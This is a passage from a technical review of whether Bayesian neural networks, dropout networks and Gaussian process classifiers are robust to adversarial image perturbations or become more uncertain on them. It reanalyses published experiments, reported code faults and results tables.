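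Bayesian neural networks avoid relying on a single set of features, but their mutual information rises only if the sampled networks disagree. An attack may fool all the samples in the same way, because adversarial examples can transfer even between separately trained networks, and samples from one region of the posterior are likely to be more alike than separately trained networks are. The mutual information is then near zero, and the averaged prediction can be as confident as a single network's.

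### Why the average gradient might vanish

A separate argument concerns the label instead of the uncertainty. Carbone and colleagues considered a Bayesian network with so many weights that it can represent any smooth function, trained on unlimited data until its loss is zero everywhere on the data manifold. They proposed that the gradient an attacker needs is then zero on average:

$$\big\langle \nabla_x L(x, \omega) \big\rangle_{p(\omega \mid \mathcal{D})} = 0 \quad \text{for almost every } x \text{ on the manifold.}$$

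A loss that is zero everywhere on the data manifold doesn't change along it, so any gradient must be perpendicular to the manifold. If the data filled every dimension around a point, there would be no perpendicular direction, and the gradient there would be zero. In this limit, gradient attacks can therefore work only if the manifold has fewer dimensions than the pixel space.

The second step uses a symmetry in which every setting of the weights has a counterpart that gives the same outputs on the manifold and the opposite gradient at the point under attack. The two settings fit the data equally well, so under an uninformative prior they have equal posterior probability and their gradients cancel.

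To illustrate the cancellation, suppose two networks give scores of $3 + 10h$ and $3 - 10h$ to an image from class 1, where $h$ is the distance from the manifold. An attacker can fool the second network by moving to $h = 0.5$, where its score is −2. The average gradient at $h = 0$ is zero, and with a logistic output the averaged probability of class 1 at $h = 0.5$ is 0.56. The averaged prediction is therefore still class 1, but its entropy rises from 0.19 to 0.69 nats. In this example, the gradients cancel and the uncertainty rises because the two networks disagree off the manifold. A posterior approximation that covered only the second network and others like it would produce neither effect.

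Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, described the cancellation in the earlier paper as a conjecture and proved it. An infinitely wide Bayesian network is a Gaussian process, and so is its derivative, which makes the expected gradient tractable. The proof assumes that the data manifold is a flat subspace. The RBF formula above shows why this helps. For small $h$, the factor $c$ is about $1 - h^2/2\ell^2$, which has no term proportional to $h$, so the latent mean has zero slope at right angles to the data. But images don't satisfy the assumption, because a flat subspace contains the midpoint between any two of its points, and an equal blend of an image of a 3 and an image of a 7 is usually not a digit.

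Even in the limit, a zero gradient at a point on the manifold doesn't rule out adversarial examples nearby. PGD's random starting points are usually off the manifold, where the theorem doesn't cover the gradient. Carbone and colleagues also noted that nobody has a rigorous way to tell how close a real network is to the limit.

### Gradient masking in the experiments

Carbone and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST and FashionMNIST. Their HMC network had two hidden layers of 1,024 units, and their variational network had three of 512. As they averaged over more posterior samples, the gradients shrank and settled near zero after about 100 samples. They then attacked 500 images with FGSM and with 15 steps of PGD, computing gradients from 250 samples and using a stated budget of 0.1. As a control, they randomly moved each pixel up or down by the same amount.

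The attacks appeared to fail, with the HMC network still classifying 97.0% of the MNIST images correctly under PGD. Feng and colleagues examined the published code, corrected the attack and reran it.

| MNIST network | Clean, re-evaluated | Random signs, reported | FGSM, reported | FGSM, re-evaluated | PGD, reported | PGD, re-evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 95.89% | 85.0% | 96.0% | 11.62% | 97.0% | 2.19% |
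| Variational inference | 97.35% | 95.6% | 93.6% | 51.45% | 93.8% | 0.07% |

In the original results, random changes reduced the HMC network's accuracy to 85.0%, so PGD had missed some misclassified images within the budget. Random changes did more damage than PGD in three of the four combinations of dataset and inference method. Carbone and colleagues took this as support for the vanishing gradient, but it is also a typical symptom of gradient masking, in which uninformative gradients make an attack fail even though adversarial examples exist.

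Feng and colleagues found three faults. The most damaging involved very large logits. If the top logit leads the others by 200, the other classes' probabilities are around $e^{-200}$, which round to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, and the gradient becomes zero too. This happened for a large fraction of the samples. To calculate the attack, they divided the logits by 100, which reduces a lead of 200 to 2 and gives a usable gradient. They then tested the resulting images on the original network.

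The code also applied the softmax twice. With ten classes, a second softmax turns a probability of 1 into 0.23, so the attack used badly flattened predictions.

The third fault was averaging the gradients of the separate networks instead of taking the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss. Suppose that one of two sampled networks gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 and the other gives it 0.01. In a two-class problem, averaging the gradients puts 99 times as much weight on the second network, even though the attack has already succeeded against it. The gradient of the averaged prediction's loss weights the two networks equally. This difference disappears in the theoretical limit, because all the networks give the same output on the manifold, but it matters for real networks.

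The corrections may not account for all of the fall in accuracy, because Feng and colleagues used a budget of 0.3 and 40 steps of PGD, while Carbone and colleagues reported a budget of 0.1 and 15 steps. However, the default budget in the attack code that Feng and colleagues reprint is also 0.3, so there is some doubt about which budget produced the original figures.

Feng and colleagues dispute that the infinite limit explains how these networks behave, but they don't dispute its mathematics. When they benchmarked networks they had trained themselves, they again found no meaningful robustness. Bortolussi and colleagues (2025) still claimed robustness in the journal version of their paper, which the journal had accepted in March 2024. They also reported that Bayesian networks resisted gradient-free attacks better than ordinary networks did. Gradient masking can't explain that result, but a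 network isn't robust if another kind of attack succeeds within the same budget.

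## Are Bayesian neural networks more uncertain on adversarial examples than on clean inputs?

In early experiments on handwritten digits, Bayesian neural networks were more uncertain after a single-step attack than on clean images. The evidence that this also holds for iterative attacks and photographs is much weaker, and a check of the code invalidated the best-known positive result on photographs. Most of these experiments used Monte Carlo dropout because it was the easiest approximation to run.

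### Dropout networks on MNIST

Li and Gal trained fully connected networks with three hidden layers of 1,000 units on MNIST. They used dropout with $\alpha$ set to 0, 0.5 or 1, and compared these networks with an ordinary network of the same size. For each prediction they averaged ten dropout passes. Their single-step attack was a version of FGSM that lowers the probability of the class the network predicts, so it doesn't need the true label. They increased the step size from 0 to 0.5, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and plotted accuracy and predictive entropy.

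The ordinary network began to make mistakes but stayed confident. At a step size of 0.2, it confidently mislabelled a 7 that a person could still recognise. The dropout networks also made mistakes, but their entropy was high and kept rising with the step size. The network trained with $\alpha = 1$ kept the most accuracy.

The results at the largest steps in this test are weak evidence, because a change of 0.5 per pixel can turn both black and white into the same mid-grey, and any sensible classifier should be uncertain about a blank grey square. The rise in uncertainty at steps of 0.1 or 0.2, where the digits are still legible, is better evidence.

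Li and Gal also tried an iterative attack that pushed images of all the other digits towards class 0, changing each pixel by 0.01 per step. After 40 steps, the ordinary network confidently classified a 7 as a 0, while the dropout networks were still fairly uncertain. Where a dropout network became confident, the altered image looked like a 0, so the label was arguably right and the image was no longer an adversarial example in the usual sense. This result is more impressive than the single-step one because raising the probability of one class tends to lower the entropy. But the experiment covers only one target class, and the claim about how the images looked rests on visual inspection.

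The ordinary network differed from the others in both training and prediction, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of averaging over dropout passes. Training with dropout might have made the networks less confident even with dropout switched off at test time. Li and Gal also didn't compare adversarial perturbations with random noise. They interpreted the rise as epistemic uncertainty, but they measured predictive entropy, which also includes aleatoric uncertainty.

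In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman and colleagues (2017) built a detector that combined the variance of the outputs across dropout passes with a density estimate, which measures how close an input lies to the bulk of the training data. The detector could work well even if one of these signals contributed little, so its success would not show that dropout uncertainty is enough by itself. Carlini and Wagner later broke the detector with an attack designed for it.

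### Attacked digits and noisy digits

Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017), in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, compared four kinds of Bayesian network on MNIST and included the noise test that Li and Gal had left out. The four were:

- Bayes by Backprop, with two hidden layers of 1,200 units.
- Probabilistic backpropagation, with two hidden layers of 400 units. It gives each weight an independent Gaussian and updates it by matching means and variances.
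- A variational matrix Gaussian network, also with two layers of 400 units, which allows correlations between the weights in a layer.
- Monte Carlo dropout in a small convolutional network, with a dropout rate of 0.5 in its dense layer.

The dropout network was the only convolutional one, so differences between it and the others could come from the architecture instead of the inference method.

Rawat and colleagues attacked each network with FGSM, using 100 weight samples to estimate the gradient of the loss on the averaged prediction. This is the correct gradient for a Bayesian network, and several later studies got it wrong. They measured predictive entropy, mutual information and the variation ratio, which is the share of sampled networks that do not predict the most common label. If 70 of 100 sampled networks predict "3", the variation ratio is 0.30. Unlike the other two measures, it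 does not depend on how confident each sampled network is.

As the attack grew stronger, accuracy fell quickly and all three measures rose for all four networks. The same happened in a black-box test, which used adversarial examples made on a separately trained convolutional network. Probabilistic backpropagation was the most sensitive, with a sharp rise even for changes too small to see.

Gaussian noise had almost the same effect on the uncertainty as FGSM. Rawat and colleagues plotted mutual information against the probability of the predicted class, and the plots for FGSM examples with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and for images with noise of standard deviation 0.5 looked very similar. The two changes are also about the same size, each with an $L_2$ length of about 14 before any clipping.

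They concluded that the networks treat adversarial examples as inputs far from the training data, and that the networks' uncertainty could therefore be used to detect them. Because of the similarity, however, such a detector would also reject noisy images. This problem is worst when the noise is mild. In most of the networks, accuracy fell more slowly under noise than under attack, so the detector would reject many noisy images that the network would have classified correctly.

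Their tests on noise also cast doubt on the idea that uncertainty measures distance from the data. Probabilistic backpropagation was highly confident on images of random pixels drawn to match the statistics of MNIST. Dropout also gave high class probabilities to one of these noise sets. A network can evidently be sensitive to small changes to a digit and still be confident about images that look nothing like one.

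Rawat and colleagues did not build a detector or report how often one would be wrong, and they present their results only in plots. Feng and colleagues dismiss the evidence for detection because it covers only MNIST and FGSM, a weak attack.

### Mutual information on cats and dogs

Smith and Gal addressed both limits by using iterative attacks and photographs. They argued that a detector should use mutual information instead of entropy, and first illustrated this on MNIST. They took 3,000 random pairs of digits from different classes and made two images halfway between the digits in each pair. The first image blends the pixels, which gives an overlay of both digits, unlike anything in the training set. The second blends the compressed codes of an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct images, which gives a plausible but ambiguous digit.

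Entropy was high for both kinds of blend, but mutual information was high mainly for the pixel blends, as expected if it increases for unfamiliar images and not for ambiguous ones.

For the photographs, they took a residual network already trained on ImageNet (a ResNet-50, according to the code) and trained a new output layer to tell cats from dogs. They applied dropout only before that layer, so the 20 passes they averaged all used the same convolutional features.

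They used three attacks with $L_\infty$ budgets of 5 and 10 on the 0–255 pixel scale. FGSM takes a single step. The basic iterative method (BIM) is PGD without a random start, and the momentum iterative method (MIM) also carries over part of the direction from earlier steps. The detector had to separate the attacked images from a mixture of clean images and images with Gaussian noise. The table gives the detector's AUC for each measure, and the last column gives the share of labels each attack changed in the dropout network.

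| Attack and budget | Entropy, dropout off | Entropy, dropout on | Mutual information | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 5 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 56% |
| BIM, 5 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.73 | 90% |
| MIM, 5 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.66 | 92% |
| FGSM, 10 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 55% |
| BIM, 10 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.71 | 92% |
| MIM, 10 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.66 | 91% |

Mutual information was the only measure that scored above 0.5 under the iterative attacks. Smith and Gal suggested that many of the ordinary photographs were ambiguous to the network and so had high entropy, while the attacks pushed the probability of one class towards 1.

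Mutual information can rise while entropy falls. Suppose every dropout pass gives a clean photograph a 0.7 probability of showing a cat. The prediction's entropy is 0.61 nats and its mutual information is zero. After an attack, half the passes give "dog" a probability of 0.99 and half give it 0.85. The entropy falls to 0.28, but the mutual information rises to 0.04 because the passes now disagree slightly.

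Where entropy had an AUC of 0.07 in the table, a detector that flagged unusually *low* entropy would have scored 0.93, well above the best score for mutual information. Smith and Gal did not draw this conclusion. The detector would be fragile, because an attacker could avoid it by stopping closer to the decision boundary.

Uncertainty barely distinguished FGSM examples from clean inputs. When Smith and Gal counted only the adversarial examples that had changed the label, mutual information scored 0.50 at the smaller budget and 0.49 at the larger one, which is chance. The clear rise in uncertainty under single-step attacks on MNIST did not appear on these photographs. The per-pixel budget was also much smaller here, since 10/255 is about 0.04 and the MNIST studies went up to 0.5.

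In all six of Smith and Gal's tests, attacks succeeded more often with dropout on than with it off, although they wrote that dropout networks are harder to attack than deterministic ones. For example, BIM with a budget of 5 changed 90% of the labels with dropout on and 76% with it off. They also noted that switching dropout on lowered this network's accuracy on ordinary images, which is unusual and may have contributed to the higher success rates.

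### The gaps in dropout uncertainty

Smith and Gal did not present dropout as a convincing defence. Their map of digit images showed the same kind of holes in dropout uncertainty that Gal and Smith later reported. For example, the network confidently classified one shapeless image as a 2.

They blamed the approximation, because dropout covers only the region around one peak of the posterior. An attacker can then search for inputs that all the sampled networks misclassify.

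As a remedy, they proposed an ensemble of dropout networks trained from different starting points, averaging all their passes together. Even a small ensemble filled some of the holes on the map. They did not test the ensemble against attacks, and they conceded that it would match the true posterior only if the posterior had many peaks of about equal weight and training reached each of them about equally often. Gal and Smith's later map of an HMC network had no holes, which supports the diagnosis, at least for a small problem.

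### Errors in the cats-and-dogs code

Feng and colleagues went through the published code for the cats-and-dogs experiment and found three faults.

The first concerns batch normalisation, which rescales a network's features by their mean and variance. During training these values come from the current batch of images, but at test time they should be fixed so that the prediction for one image doesn't depend on the others. The code put the whole network in training mode, which leaves dropout on but also makes batch normalisation use the current batch. It then processed the clean, noisy and attacked images in separate batches, so the network's output for each image could reflect which group the image belonged to. This information would not be available to a deployed detector.

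The second fault was in how the code clipped the noisy images' pixel values, which Feng and colleagues call cropping. The images were on a scale of roughly 0 to 255, but the code limited every value to the range from 0 to 1. Almost every pixel became 0 or 1, so the noisy images lost most of their content and looked much alike. Their mutual information was very low, and the detector accepted them easily.

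This fault alone could produce a good score. Suppose that half of the images a detector should accept are clean and half are spoiled, and that the spoiled ones always have lower mutual information than the adversarial examples. A detector that couldn't distinguish adversarial examples from clean images at all would then have an AUC of $\tfrac12 \times 0.5 + \tfrac12 \times 1 = 0.75$, which is higher than any score in the table.

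The spoiled images may also have exaggerated the contrast between mutual information and entropy. With the same half-and-half mixture, an AUC of 0.07 requires the spoiled images to have higher entropy than the adversarial examples in at least 86% of comparisons. That would happen if every dropout pass gave a spoiled image about equal probabilities of showing a cat or a dog. Such images would have high entropy but low mutual information, so including them would make entropy look worse and mutual information look better.

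The third fault was that the attack applied softmax twice, as in Carbone and colleagues' code. With only two classes, this should have little effect. The loss still falls whenever the true class becomes more probable, so the gradient for each pixel keeps its sign, and these attacks use only the sign or a normalised gradient. Apart from rounding errors at extreme probabilities, the steps should be the same. The first two faults are therefore more likely to explain the original result.

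After the corrections, Feng and colleagues attacked the network again with a budget of 10/255 and plotted its selective accuracy. The curves were flat or falling, whereas a useful detector would have made them rise. With ten steps of PGD, the detector was no better than chance, and with 40 steps it rejected more clean images than adversarial ones. Mutual information did no better than total uncertainty.

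They did not publish corrected AUC values, so the exact drop from 0.73 is unknown. The curves are enough to reject the claim that mutual information detects these attacks. The corrected test kept the original design, with dropout only at the end, so it doesn't show whether mutual information would do better in a network with dropout in every layer.

### A more recent positive result

Newer papers also claim that dropout uncertainty rises under attack. In *Attribution Graphs and Causal Probing for Mechanistic Discovery and Bias Repair*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2025) report this as a side result of a study on bias in generative models. They trained a convolutional network to recognise attributes in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. Its accuracy fell from 89.7% on clean images to 23.7% under FGSM attacks, 0.5% under BIM and zero under PGD.

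Mohammad and Bayazıt describe the uncertainty from Monte Carlo dropout as "stable" on clean images, with a "sharp rise" under attack, and conclude that it is a reliable way to flag anomalous inputs. But their table has these words instead of numbers and doesn't show which of the three attacks caused the rise. A rise under FGSM would fit the older MNIST results, while a rise under PGD would conflict with the corrected cats-and-dogs test. They also don't compare the attacked faces with noisy ones or report how many clean images a detector would reject by mistake.

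All three attacks were designed only to cause misclassification, as were those in the original experiments by Li and Gal, Rawat and colleagues, and Smith and Gal. These positive results therefore don't cover an attacker who also tries to keep the uncertainty low.

### Why stronger attacks can lower the uncertainty

An attack can reduce uncertainty without targeting it. FGSM takes one large step in a direction that raises the loss at the original image but may not raise it further along. This often leaves the image between classes, where the prediction is uncertain. An iterative attack recomputes its direction at every step and continues to raise the loss after the label has changed.

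With two classes, a higher loss eventually means a lower entropy. The loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the true class. At a loss of 1, $p$ is 0.37 and the entropy is 0.66 nats, so the network is wrong but very unsure. At a loss of 5, $p$ is 0.007 and the entropy is only 0.04 nats. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy, so it is low too.

With ten classes, the link between true-class probability and entropy is looser. At a true-class probability of 0.007, the entropy is 2.22 nats if the other nine classes share the rest equally, and 0.04 nats if a single class takes it all. An iterative attack on digits can therefore leave the uncertainty high, as in Li and Gal's targeted test. But in the ten-class benchmark Feng and colleagues ran on their own networks, PGD made most of the detectors reject clean images before adversarial ones, while FGSM did not.

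Single-step results are a poor guide to security because FGSM and PGD affect uncertainty differently. An attacker who can compute one gradient can usually compute 40, and the extra steps make the network both more likely to choose the wrong label and more confident in it. The most favourable evidence that uncertainty rises under an iterative attack is still the increase in entropy in Gal and Smith's HMC network, but that attack was weak.

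## Are Gaussian process classifiers and hybrids more uncertain on adversarial examples?

Gaussian process (GP) classifiers and hybrids often become more uncertain when a single-step attack makes a large change to an input, though not on every dataset. The evidence is much weaker for attacks that make the smallest change needed to alter the label. A GP hybrid was uncertain on such examples, but so were ordinary networks, and a rejection rule for a pure GP classifier missed nearly all of them.

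### Single-step attacks on the GPDNN

Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that shallow networks of RBF units are immune to adversarial examples but generalise poorly, and they struggled to train deep ones. The GPDNN, which puts a GP layer with an RBF kernel on top of a convolutional network, looked like a way to get both immunity and good generalisation. Bradshaw and colleagues trained one to 99.3% accuracy on MNIST. They compared it with a plain network that had the same convolutional layers (99.0%) and a deeper plain network with four convolutional layers (99.6%).

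They first attacked the GPDNN and the smaller plain network with FGSM, using each model's own gradients, and plotted the error rate against $\varepsilon$. Pixel values ran from −1 to 1, so an $\varepsilon$ of 0.6 on their scale equals the usual MNIST budget of 0.3. The GPDNN's error rose much more slowly than the plain network's.

Bradshaw and colleagues warned that this might reflect a weakness of FGSM. On an easy dataset like MNIST, the features of each class probably form a separate cluster. The quickest way to lower the true class's probability is then to leave its cluster, and with an RBF kernel this can lead into empty space instead of towards another class. The scores there shrink towards the prior, but the true class can still have the highest score. FGSM computes its direction only once, so it can't turn towards another cluster.

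Adversarial examples made against the plain network caused the GPDNN to make more errors than examples made with its own gradients. An attacker with full access to a model should do at least as well as one without it, so this is a typical sign of gradient masking. The GPDNN still made fewer errors than the plain network under attack, but a deeper plain network with no GP layer did about as well as the GPDNN in both error rate and log likelihood.

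The clearest benefit of the GP layer was that its entropy rose far more quickly than the plain network's. At large $\varepsilon$ it approached $\log 10 = 2.30$ nats, the entropy of a uniform guess among ten classes. An RBF layer should give near-uniform predictions for features far from all the inducing points. But the attacker had optimised these examples against a different model, and nothing in the attack pushed the GPDNN's features towards another class.

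### Small changes to photographs

On CIFAR-10, Bradshaw and colleagues used a shallower network than their DenseNet and counted only images that every model had classified correctly before the attack. FGSM now worked well against the GPDNN. They suggested that the features no longer formed neat clusters, since the models misclassified more than a fifth of the ordinary test images.

The GPDNN still had a smaller rise in error, a smaller drop in log likelihood and generally higher entropy than the plain network. The version that learned the robustmax constant $\beta$ did best. Some of this advantage comes from the minimum probability that robustmax gives each class rather than from the GP. This minimum limits how far the log likelihood can fall and raises the entropy of the predictions for all images, clean or attacked.

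Bradshaw and colleagues then repeated the test with smaller perturbations, starting from a change of about one brightness level out of 256 in each colour value. They described both models as very fragile, although the GPDNN did somewhat better. Unlike on MNIST, examples made against one model rarely fooled the other.

### The Carlini-Wagner attack on the GPDNN

The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that alters the predicted label, so it should expose a model that seems robust only because FGSM perturbs the image in a poor direction. Bradshaw and colleagues ran its $L_2$ version on 1,000 images from each dataset.

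| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attacks on the plain networks | 0 | 0 |
| Failed attacks on the GPDNN | 381 | 207 |
| Average extra distance needed for the GPDNN | 0.529 | 0.071 |
| Pixel scale | −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

The attack's failures can't show that the GPDNN has no adversarial examples near those images. The attack has no perturbation budget, so it can change an image as much as it needs to. Images that the GPDNN assigns to another class certainly exist, because it correctly classifies over 99% of MNIST digits. If the attack finds no such image at any distance, the search has failed. Bradshaw and colleagues cautioned that they had used the attack's default settings without tuning them.

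The way they adapted the attack may have contributed to the failures. It works on logits, which a GPDNN doesn't have, because its GP layer gives each class score a distribution instead of a single value. Bradshaw and colleagues took the final class probabilities and calculated the difference in logits that would have produced them in a softmax network. This is the difference between the log probabilities:

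$$Z_l - Z_i = \log p(y=l \mid x) - \log p(y=i \mid x).$$

The reconstructed difference can be almost flat. Suppose the true class has a mean score 3 higher than its strongest rival, and both scores have a variance of 0.1. The rival's chance of having the larger score is about $10^{-11}$, so nearly all of its final probability comes from the robustmax minimum of 0.00011. Reducing the gap between the means slightly then changes the reconstructed difference by only about a millionth of that reduction. In a softmax network, reducing the gap between two logits changes their difference by the full amount. An optimiser attacking the GPDNN could therefore have almost no gradient to follow, even though a path to another class exists. Feng and colleagues found the same kind of saturation in the attacks on Bayesian networks.

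Among successful attacks, the difference is real but small. On MNIST, the extra $L_2$ distance is 0.26 with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, about the same as moving one pixel a quarter of the way from black to white. By comparison, the usual $L_\infty$ budget of 0.3 allows an $L_2$ change of up to 8.4. These averages exclude failed attacks, so they would understate the difference if those attacks were on images that are harder to alter. The deeper plain network also needed larger changes on MNIST than the shallower one, but smaller changes than the GPDNN.

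On CIFAR-10, Bradshaw and colleagues showed an image of an aeroplane that needed a change of length 0.19 to fool the plain network and 0.32 to fool the GPDNN. For an image of a deer, the lengths were 0.04 and 0.08. All four are far below the 1.74 that the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation budget allows.

### Uncertainty at the decision boundary

The log likelihoods of the successful Carlini-Wagner examples measure the models' confidence in the true class. The typical probabilities are again geometric means.

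| Model under attack | Average log likelihood | Typical probability of the true class |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, plain network | −0.718 | 0.49 |
| MNIST, deeper plain network | −0.725 | 0.48 |
| MNIST, GPDNN | −0.828 | 0.44 |
| CIFAR-10, plain network | −0.788 | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10, GPDNN | −0.935 | 0.39 |

All five models gave the true class and one other class nearly equal probabilities, close to 0.5 each. The attack is designed to stop at that point, so an entropy threshold on the plain network would probably detect most of these examples too.

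The GPDNN may still have been somewhat more uncertain. If it gives the true class of an MNIST example a probability of 0.44, the entropy of its prediction is 0.69 nats when one other class takes all the rest, and 1.25 nats when another class also has 0.44 and the remaining eight share what is left equally. The corresponding range for the plain network is 0.69 to 0.84 nats. The log likelihood alone doesn't determine where in these ranges the models fell. A fairer test would push the examples well past the decision boundary and check whether the GPDNN stayed uncertain there.

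Examples that just cross one model's decision boundary also rarely fool another model. The GPDNN misclassified 0.9% of the MNIST examples made against the smaller plain network, close to its 0.7% error on clean digits. Its average log likelihood on these examples was −0.056, compared with −0.038 on the clean test set, so its confidence barely changed and gave almost no sign that the images had been altered.

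### Digits from a different source

Bradshaw and colleagues also tested their MNIST models on photographs of house numbers, which they converted to greyscale and shrank to the size of MNIST images. This test is a change of domain, not an attack, but it shows how the GP layer behaves on images that differ greatly from the training data.

| Model trained on MNIST | Accuracy on house numbers | Average log likelihood |
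|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 30.4% | −4.69 |
| GPDNN | 27.6% | −2.15 |
| Deeper plain network | 37.1% | −2.84 |
| Deeper GPDNN | 23.2% | −2.60 |
| Uniform guess | 10% | −2.30 |

The smaller GPDNN made slightly more mistakes than the matching plain network but was much less confident in them. The robustmax minimum can't explain this, because the model would have scored about −6.6 with 27.6% accuracy and full confidence in every answer.

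Even so, its score was only slightly better than that of a uniform guess, and the deeper GPDNN's was worse. On another set of digits, ANOMNIST, the deeper plain network had both the highest accuracy and the best log likelihood, at −0.46 compared with −0.82 and −0.86 for the two hybrids. The GP layer helped most when the network beneath it made many mistakes. The house-number test is easier than an attack, because nobody chose the photographs to produce misleading features.

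### Pure Gaussian process classifiers

In a hybrid, high or low uncertainty could come from the network's features or from the GP layer. A pure GP classifier has no network, so its uncertainty comes from the GP alone. In *How Wrong Am I?*, Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2017) attacked a pure GP classifier that used an RBF kernel on four two-class problems: detecting spam emails, detecting malicious PDF files, and distinguishing the MNIST digit pairs 1 and 9, and 3 and 8.

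They derived a version of FGSM for the GP classifier. Since the latent variance never changes the predicted label, the attack needs only the gradient of the latent mean. For an RBF kernel, it is

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial x_*} = \frac{1}{\ell^2}\sum_i w_i\, k(x_*, x_i)\,(x_i - x_*), \qquad \mathbf{w} = K^{-1}\boldsymbol{\mu}.$$

Each term of the gradient points along the line between the attacked input $x_*$ and a training input $x_i$. The sign of the weight $w_i$ determines whether moving towards that training input raises or lowers the score, and the kernel gives nearby training inputs more influence. The attack follows the signs of the gradient and ignores the variance.

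Grosse and colleagues used uncertainty as a defence by rejecting any input outside a 95% confidence interval, without tuning the threshold. The table gives the share of inputs rejected, whether or not the attack had changed their labels. The single-step attack uses the GP classifier's own gradient. The Carlini-Wagner examples come from a deep network that imitates a related GP model, so they are a transfer attack on the classifier.

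| Task | Clean | Single step, ε = 0.1 | Single step, ε = 0.2 | Single step, ε = 0.4 | Carlini-Wagner, $L_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 8.1% | 44.6% | 100% | 100% | 0.0% |
| MNIST, 1 or 9 | 8.9% | 9.0% | 32.0% | 100% | 0.0% |
| MNIST, 3 or 8 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Malware | 11.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | not reported |

On spam and on 1 against 9, the rule worked as the off-distribution argument predicts, and it rejected every example altered by a large single-step change. On 3 against 8, it rejected nothing, although the classifier labelled only about half of the images correctly at $\varepsilon = 0.4$. The two digit tasks use the same kind of image, the same kernel and the same attack, so a good result on one pair of digits is weak evidence that the rule will work on another. The malware result is less worrying, because the classifier still labelled about 95% of the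 altered files correctly, so there were few errors to catch.

The defence did much worse against the Carlini-Wagner examples. They reduced the classifier's accuracy to 53% on 3 against 8, 57% on 1 against 9 and 62% on spam. The rule rejected none of them, although it rejected about 8% of clean emails and 9% of clean digits in the 1-against-9 task.

Grosse and colleagues suggested a link to the RBF kernel, which measures $L_2$ distance, the same distance this attack minimises. The attack therefore raises the latent variance as little as possible for a given change of label, even though it was not designed to control the variance. Attacks that changed only a few input features gave a less regular pattern. One of them made the largest changes on 1 against 9 but affected the uncertainty less than others that changed fewer features.

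They also tested a GP latent variable model, which compresses each input to a few dimensions (six for most tasks and 32 for spam) and leaves the classification to a separate algorithm. Its average variance hardly changed on MNIST. In the task of telling 1s from 9s, it was 0.0083 both on clean images and at every strength of the single-step attack on the GP classifier.

These figures come from the February 2018 version of the paper. The authors withdrew the paper in January 2019, calling its reasoning incomplete. They explained that a modified attack could get past the uncertainty thresholds, and referred readers to a new paper that constructs adversarial examples with high confidence and low uncertainty. They did not say that the measurements were wrong, but they retracted the argument, based on those measurements, that simple thresholds already reject adversarial examples in many situations.

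### What the length-scale changes

Grosse, Smith and Backes (2018), in *Killing Four Birds with one Gaussian Process*, tested how much the length-scale matters by fixing it before training instead of fitting it. For each of eight tasks, they trained one GP classifier with a short length-scale and one with a long length-scale, choosing values that gave similar accuracy. On the task of telling 1 from 9, for example, accuracy was 98.3% with a length-scale of 1 and 99.5% with a length-scale of 8. All the adversarial examples were made by attacking other models and then transferred to the GP classifiers.

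They expected the long length-scale to be safer, because its smoother function should need a larger perturbation to produce the same change in output. The long length-scale classified more examples correctly under highly optimised attacks such as the $L_2$ Carlini-Wagner attack, but the short length-scale did better against single-step attacks with $\varepsilon$ above 0.01.

The sizes of the changes fit this pattern. A single step with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ can move an MNIST image by 2.8 in $L_2$ distance. The kernel value between the original and altered images is then 0.94 with a length-scale of 8, but only 0.02 with a length-scale of 1. With the shorter length-scale, a change of length 0.5 still gives a kernel value of 0.88. According to Grosse and colleagues, the short length-scale also makes the decision boundary more irregular, so a small, well-aimed change can cross it.

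They then let the classifiers reject an input if its latent mean was zero, the value an RBF kernel gives far from all the training data. This made no difference with the long length-scale, because the classifier remained confident even in regions without data. With the short length-scale, rejection usually helped or did nothing. It also removed many of the cases in which the long length-scale had seemed better, because in those cases the classifier with the short length-scale had no information about the input and assigned it to a default class that happened to be wrong.

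However, rejection can greatly reduce accuracy on clean data. On a set of Android apps, the classifier with the short length-scale had a clean accuracy of 94% without rejection and 54.4% with it. The short length-scale evidently made many ordinary apps look unfamiliar, as well as attacked ones. On MNIST, rejection caused no such drop.

Grosse and colleagues also proved, for GP regression on class labels, that some conflict of this kind is unavoidable. Imagine a GP that assigns labels only inside small balls around its training points and rejects everything else. If the kernel value between any two training points is zero, the covariance matrix is the identity, and the prediction near a training point $x_n$ is simply

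$$y_* = k(x_*, x_n)\,y_n.$$

Rejecting weak outputs then guarantees that nothing outside the balls gets a label. This classifier is safe if each ball contains only one class, but it is just a nearest-neighbour rule with a cut-off. To generalise, a classifier must combine contributions from several training points, and their combined output must be strong enough to label some inputs outside the balls. Adversarial examples can occur in those labelled regions. The proof shows only that a fixed safety radius around the training data can't protect a model that generalises beyond it, not that any particular GP has many adversarial examples.

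### Later tests

More recent experiments with GP layers still rely heavily on FGSM and MNIST. Javed, Mihaylova and Bouaynaya (2022), in *Robustness analysis of Gaussian process convolutional neural network with uncertainty quantification*, put a GP layer on a network with two convolutional layers. They drew samples from the GP layer, passed each through a softmax and took the variance of the resulting probabilities. They plotted this variance against FGSM attack strength and identified a range in which rising variance could give early warning.

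The attack may have been weaker than it looks, because Javed and colleagues describe using the gradient of the feature extractor's output, which leaves out the GP layer that the attacker would also need to fool. They don't report accuracy under the attack, so the plot doesn't show how many of the uncertain predictions were wrong. The variance also responded to random noise, so a detector based on it would probably flag noisy digits as well as attacked ones.

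Javed and colleagues added a training loss that encourages stable predictions on similar neighbouring images. Two versions of this loss lowered the variance on clean digits, and one of them also made the variance more responsive to the attack. Accuracy on clean digits was 97% with either version and 88% without the extra loss, both low for MNIST. The GP layer took 1.18 minutes on a test that took 7.27 minutes with 100 passes of Monte Carlo dropout.

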